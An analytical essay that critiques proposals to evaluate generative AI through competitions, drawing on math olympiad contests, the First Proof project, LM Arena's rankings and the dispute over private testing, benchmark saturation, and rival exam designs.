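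Nobody has published that correlation for the teams in an AIMO contest, but Nitarach estimated it for repeated attempts by a single model and found it negative in all 19 cases that could be calculated. The formula used always gives a negative value, so this is not evidence that errors are independent across attempts. It compares the votes on one problem with an average taken from those same votes, which always reduces to −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of attempts. That is −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.067 for sixteen, exactly the values in the paper. The experiments with different prompts and models do not depend on this calculation.

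Sculley and colleagues report that whenever they have combined the submissions to a Kaggle contest, the result was little or no better than the top entry. They take this to show that contestants had already learned nearly everything they could from the data. The same thing would happen if the leading entries made the same mistakes, since combining forecasts helps most when their errors differ.

One advantage of shared models is that an organizer can measure a model's ability very precisely when hundreds of teams run it. AIMO's hosts did something similar by running gpt-oss-120b many times on the 50 private problems from 2026. With 20 attempts per problem, at least one was right on about 45.5 problems, and with 100 attempts, on about 49. The model could therefore produce the right answer to almost every problem, and entrants lost points mainly because voting among a few attempts did not select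 it.

### The models that could not enter

Both contests required models to run offline, which excluded the most capable ones because companies offer those only through an API. In March 2025, AIMO and OpenAI separately tested o3-preview, a then-unreleased OpenAI model, on that year's Olympiad problems. Nitarach, citing AIMO's account, writes that commercial models could solve all 50 with enough computing power, 16 more than the Kaggle winner solved.

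The gap is too large to be luck, but it doesn't measure only the models. Kaggle's entrants had five hours on four modest chips and had to submit one answer per problem. A system with more time can make many more attempts, and its score will be higher still if any correct attempt earns credit, as the hosts' figures for gpt-oss-120b show.

Open models can also do much better without a contest's computing limits. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system based on NVIDIA's Nemotron models that officially took part in the 2026 IMO. It scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold medal cutoff. The system used about 1,464 hours of chip time to find its six proofs, or 244 hours per problem. An entrant in that year's AIMO contest had a tenth of an hour per problem, on an older chip. The comparison is rough because writing a proof is more work than finding an answer, but the limits on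 an AIMO entry were clearly severe.

To include the leading models, an evaluator has to send them the questions. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, sends them unpublished research problems. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the project began in February 2026 with ten problems that anyone could try for about a week. It has since become more formal.

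For the third batch, mathematicians submitted problems whose solutions they had found but not made public, and the editors selected ten. Each system got one try at each problem through an API, as First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains. Testing took place between 2 and 5 October 2026, and each system had 24 hours and no human help. About 30 experts then graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them, and a wrong answer could lose a system points. First Proof (2026) announced the results on 14 October.

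OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a program by academic researchers that coordinates GPT-6 Astra and several other models, solved nine for $1,888. A difference of two problems out of ten could be luck. Both systems also solved two more problems than in the second batch, but the problems were new and may have been easier. The only open-weight entrant, built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, solved none, which is much less likely to be luck. A system with an even chance of solving each problem would fail all ten only about once in a thousand tests. One entrant cannot represent every open model, but the result shows how misleading it would be to judge the state of AI from a contest that only open models can enter.

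First Proof keeps to the over-the-wire rule by using each problem once and then publishing it. Outsiders must still trust that the companies ran the model they advertise and kept their own mathematicians away from the questions during the test. First Proof publishes the logs, code and referee reports, but outsiders cannot tell from a log of a model's replies what happened on the company's side.

The problem authors need to be careful too, because discussing a problem with a chatbot while working on it would send it over the internet months before the test. First Proof also lacks the objective scoring rule that Sculley and colleagues require of a competition, because a program cannot grade a research proof. Readers have to rely on the referees' judgment.

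Funding is another concern, because Anthropic and OpenAI, whose systems were both in the third batch, had made unrestricted donations to First Proof. First Proof says it used the money only for scientific and outreach activities. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that Anthropic had also donated to the previous round without submitting a model. A company that can choose when to take part can stay out until it expects to do well. First Proof plans its next batch for January 2027 and will test open-weight and frontier systems separately, because the gap between them has grown too wide for one test to show how the open-weight models fail.

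## Objections to leaderboards and to competitions as the standard

Some people think existing leaderboards already evaluate generative AI well enough, and others doubt that competitions would do it better. Sculley and colleagues have to answer both groups. They take LM Arena, now called Arena, more seriously than any other leaderboard.

### How LM Arena ranks models

A visitor to the site types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Counting wins would be unfair to models that had faced strong opponents, so the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method that statisticians also apply to sports. It gives each model i a positive strength π_i, chosen to fit all the votes, and assumes that

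P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A model twice as strong as its opponent should win two-thirds of their matchups. The site converts these strengths into points. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes.

The leads at the top are much smaller than that. In the week of 16–22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1527 points and the model in tenth place had 1501, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Voters comparing those two would prefer the leader only about 54% of the time. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of each other.

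Sculley and colleagues praise the site for its constant supply of new questions, which brings it close to novelty-based evaluation. But they doubt that an anonymous crowd can provide enough novelty and rigor. Visitors cannot judge highly specialized answers or ones that take days to check, and the results depend on who happens to vote. They argue that competitions let experts design difficult cases.

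### Private testing on the leaderboard

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised a different problem. They examined about 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on Chatbot Arena, as they disclose.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some companies tested many versions of a model anonymously on Chatbot Arena and then released only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 private models on the site in early 2025, and academic laboratories had none. When a company keeps the best of many versions, that version's score is partly due to luck.

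The two sides disagree about how much testing several versions raises the best score. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised it by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives 100 points for only 10 versions. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

Much of this disagreement depends on how much the versions differ in quality. If they are all equally good, their scores differ only by chance in the voting. With 3,000 votes each, the standard error is about 6 points, so the highest of 50 scores would be about 14 points too high, close to the operators' figure. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, and most of that spread would have to come from real differences between the versions.

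LMArena argues that helping companies find their best model is useful, and that any luck disappears as the released version collects new votes. This is a good answer about luck, but a company with 27 attempts still has more chances to find what Arena's voters like than a rival with one. The public also never learns how the other 26 versions did. The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first replies skipped this point, which he found the most interesting in the paper.

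Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. They do, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a company exploits that noise when it submits several copies and publishes the best one.

Their other complaint is that developers get unequal access to data. Every vote involves a real user's request, which the developers of the two models being compared may receive. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of these requests, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. Old requests help developers prepare their models because some requests recur. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

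To estimate the benefit, the group trained three copies of a small model, changing only the share of Arena data. On the ArenaHard test, the copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B, the copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly with Arena data, so the training had mostly taught the model to handle the kind of request found on Arena.

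LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests scored by an AI judge. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many points a company would gain on the live site. Some gain is likely, because ArenaHard's rankings closely match the site's. The companies that see the most of a stream of new questions can thus become familiar with the kinds of questions in it, even if few repeat.

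Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private versions, for example to three at a time. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 only partly addresses their concerns. It still lets developers test several versions and receive the scores privately. It marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which addresses lucky scores but leaves the unsuccessful versions hidden. Arena also has a commercial interest in its relations with the industry it ranks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026.

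### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for all of these rankings. Anyone who publishes a score would also publish how people checked the test, what they removed, which unstated details the test requires and what they did about leakage. That publisher would add a separate score for any part of the test that is cleaner than the rest.

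SWE-bench Pro shows why the second score matters. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI did not publish which of the public tasks it had judged broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of these tasks are sound, as OpenAI's estimate implies, at least ten points of the top score must come from broken tasks. Outsiders cannot recalculate the score for the sound tasks alone without OpenAI's list.

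Ganhotra would apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on its own programming test without explaining what the test contained. Competitions should meet the same standard. The Konwinski Prize would not have met it, because the founder's announcements did not give the scoring formula. Readers can use an audit trail to judge how far to discount a score, although it does not prevent leaks.

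### Whether anyone can check a secret test

An audit trail still depends on the auditor's reliability. The 2026 position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should publish the evidence itself: every question, the test conditions, and each model's answers and scores. Its authors built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models.

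In one analysis, they grouped about 1,000 simple deduction puzzles according to which ones models tended to solve together. In a typical puzzle, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the question is what Emily fears. The three groups matched the answers almost perfectly. In one group, every answer was "sheep". Models apparently favored certain animals as answers, so their scores partly reflected this habit instead of their ability to reason, and the overall percentages could not have shown that.

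This is a serious objection to secret tests, because a hidden test with the same flaw could produce misleading scores for years. Sculley and colleagues reply that robustness should come before reproducibility. For most competitions, though, the two conflict only over when to release the test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* accepts hidden test sets, restricted access and delayed publication. An organizer who writes new tasks for each round can publish the old ones when the round ends, as First Proof does.

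The conflict is harder to avoid when tasks are too expensive to replace. Even then, the organizer can keep the tasks secret and publish a table of which entries solved each one. Researchers could check the table for suspicious tasks that weak entries solve and strong entries miss. In the AI Mathematical Olympiad, such a table would also help show how much the teams' mistakes overlapped.

### Whether hiding a test keeps it useful

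A test can also stop being informative even when nothing has leaked. This happens through benchmark saturation, when the best models score so close together, near the highest scores anyone has achieved, that the test can no longer distinguish them. Unlike contaminated scores, these may be accurate, because all the leading models have learned to do the task.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks. For each one they took the gap between the first and fifth models' scores, s₁ and s₅, and compared it with SE, the standard error of that gap:

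R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and near 0 when the models clearly differ. They found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks scored at least 0.7, which they call high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks under two years old and 54.5% among those over five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant.

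They found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If hiding a test halved its chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least two of the four were saturated, so a sample this small could easily miss a large benefit.

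The index also depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues count questions when calculating the error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they use the square root of a test's actual number of questions. If the first model scores 90% and the fifth 86% on a test of 400 questions, the index is 0.86 (high) when calculated with 20 questions and 0.05 (low) with all 400. When the group used the full numbers, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18.3% stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands. The formula itself also partly produces the finding that larger tests are less saturated.

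Keeping a test's problems secret helps make its scores trustworthy, but the test still gets easier as models improve. Competitions handle this well because each round can use harder tasks, as the Olympiad's did. Within a round, they can become too easy like any other test. If the provisional top score of 46 out of 50 in 2026 is right, that set of problems can barely distinguish better entries.

### Whether a contest score predicts real use

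A company choosing a model wants to know how it will perform at work, but a contest may reward something else. Sculley and colleagues answer with OpenVaccine, a contest to predict how quickly mRNA, the molecule used in some vaccines, breaks down. According to the paper, entrants improved on the best existing predictions by 25% within four weeks, and the hosts then confirmed that the methods also worked on much longer molecules than any in the contest.

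This is a good example because the check on longer molecules tested the winning methods outside the conditions they were built for. The 25% refers to better predictions, not to a longer-lasting vaccine. The example is also a single success, chosen from more than a decade of contests, on a task with measurable physical answers. Generative models often do tasks for which no laboratory can supply the right answer.

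Competition hosts can make scoring mistakes even if, as Sculley and colleagues argue, they have strong incentives to choose good scoring rules. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reviews a contest for AI agents that carry out industrial maintenance tasks. One part of the score was supposed to count for 10%, but the organizers left it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the other parts ran from 0 to 100, so it contributed at most 0.05 points. Correcting the error would have swapped first and second place. On one of the two tracks, public scores also failed to predict hidden ones, although 13 teams are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

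It is not yet known how well competitions predict real performance, and Sculley and colleagues list the question as a topic for future meta-analyses. Organizers can retest the winners under realistic conditions, as the OpenVaccine hosts did. Some critics would skip public tests and let each company try models on its own work. Sculley and colleagues accept this for highly specialized uses, but warn that the field would lose shared knowledge about why models succeed or fail.

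### Good work that misses the deadline

One objection to competitions is that they close, whereas a permanent benchmark can be used to test new ideas at any time. Sculley and colleagues reply that little is lost, because they have observed that combining a competition's entries barely improves on the best one. They give no figures and do not name the competitions.

Even if the observation is right, it does not answer the objection. Every entry in the combination arrived before the deadline, so the result cannot include an idea that needed another six months. Late entries, which Kaggle accepts for many finished contests, would be better evidence. Kaggle could compare them with the winning entries, but would have to account for the fact that latecomers can read the winners' published methods.

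A better defense of the deadline is that it keeps the tasks new for every team. How much it hurts latecomers then depends on how long they must wait for the next round. Most teams can tolerate a few months, but in protein function prediction, the three-year wait between CAFA rounds could outlast a research grant.

### The authors' interests

Google, which owns Kaggle and employs the authors, supported the paper and also develops some of the models that people want to evaluate. Kaggle's citations list two of the authors among the organizers of CAFA 5, three for the second Olympiad contest and four for an earlier contest on Arena votes. All the contests that the paper presents as successes ran on Kaggle.

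None of this makes the argument wrong. OpenAI had no stake in Kaggle when it found that models had memorized parts of SWE-bench Verified, and anyone can follow the reasoning for why published tests leak. The paper also describes embarrassing leaks in Kaggle's own contests, which an advertisement would have left out.

Their position matters more for claims that rest on private experience. These include the claim about combining entries, the report that every major language model they tested knew Kaggle's test sets, and the assurance that large communities find leaks quickly. Such claims deserve less weight until somebody publishes the data. The authors' interests are also a reason to ask whether another host or kind of test would work as well.

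### Two rival designs

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose an exam in which entrants do not know even the type of task in advance. The organizers would publish the rules, such as time limits and answer formats, and collect problems through an open call. Entrants would submit a fixed system before seeing any of the problems. The organizers would run every system with the same software and then publish the tasks, the code and the results.

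To prove that nobody had altered the tasks, they would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the encrypted files beforehand. Any later change to the files would produce a different fingerprint.

In a typical Kaggle contest, teams know the task for months and build a system for it, so the winning score measures how well people can solve that problem with AI. The Cruz and Aji exam would measure how well a system handles tasks that nobody prepared it for, which is closer to what buyers of a general-purpose model want to know. A company could still try many versions privately, but it could not choose among them by their scores on the hidden tasks.

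The exam would also admit models that run only on their developers' servers. Their results would appear separately, with lower assurance, because organizers cannot see what happens behind an API. Sending the tasks to those servers would count as a leak under the over-the-wire rule, but the organizers plan to publish the tasks afterward. The main weakness is that a few surprise tasks may favor one model by chance. Cruz and Aji have not yet tried the design.

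Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, compare AI evaluation with supervised exams such as the SAT, an American college admissions test. Their prototype, PeerBench, runs continuously. Contributors write secret tests, reviewers rate them, and better-rated tests count for more. As new tests arrive, the system retires and publishes old ones. In the full design, participants would also put down a deposit that they could lose for misconduct.

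Peer review might catch faulty tests like those in SWE-bench Verified, but its incentives are questionable. Reviewers gain reputation by agreeing with the consensus, and they can see each other's ratings, so a reviewer who alone notices a subtle fault has a reason not to report it.

Wohnig and colleagues differ most from Sculley and colleagues on when models should be tested. They agree that the fairest test gives all models the same secret questions at the same time and never reuses them. They plan to offer such sessions, but their prototype prioritizes scoring each model as soon as it arrives. A developer's new model may therefore get questions that its previous model has already received. They acknowledge this risk and treat the first score as preliminary until those questions are retired.

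They also suggest that a neutral body, such as the US standards agency NIST or the industry consortium MLCommons, could run the exams and pay for them with modest entry fees and public money. That would avoid relying on a platform whose owner also develops AI models.
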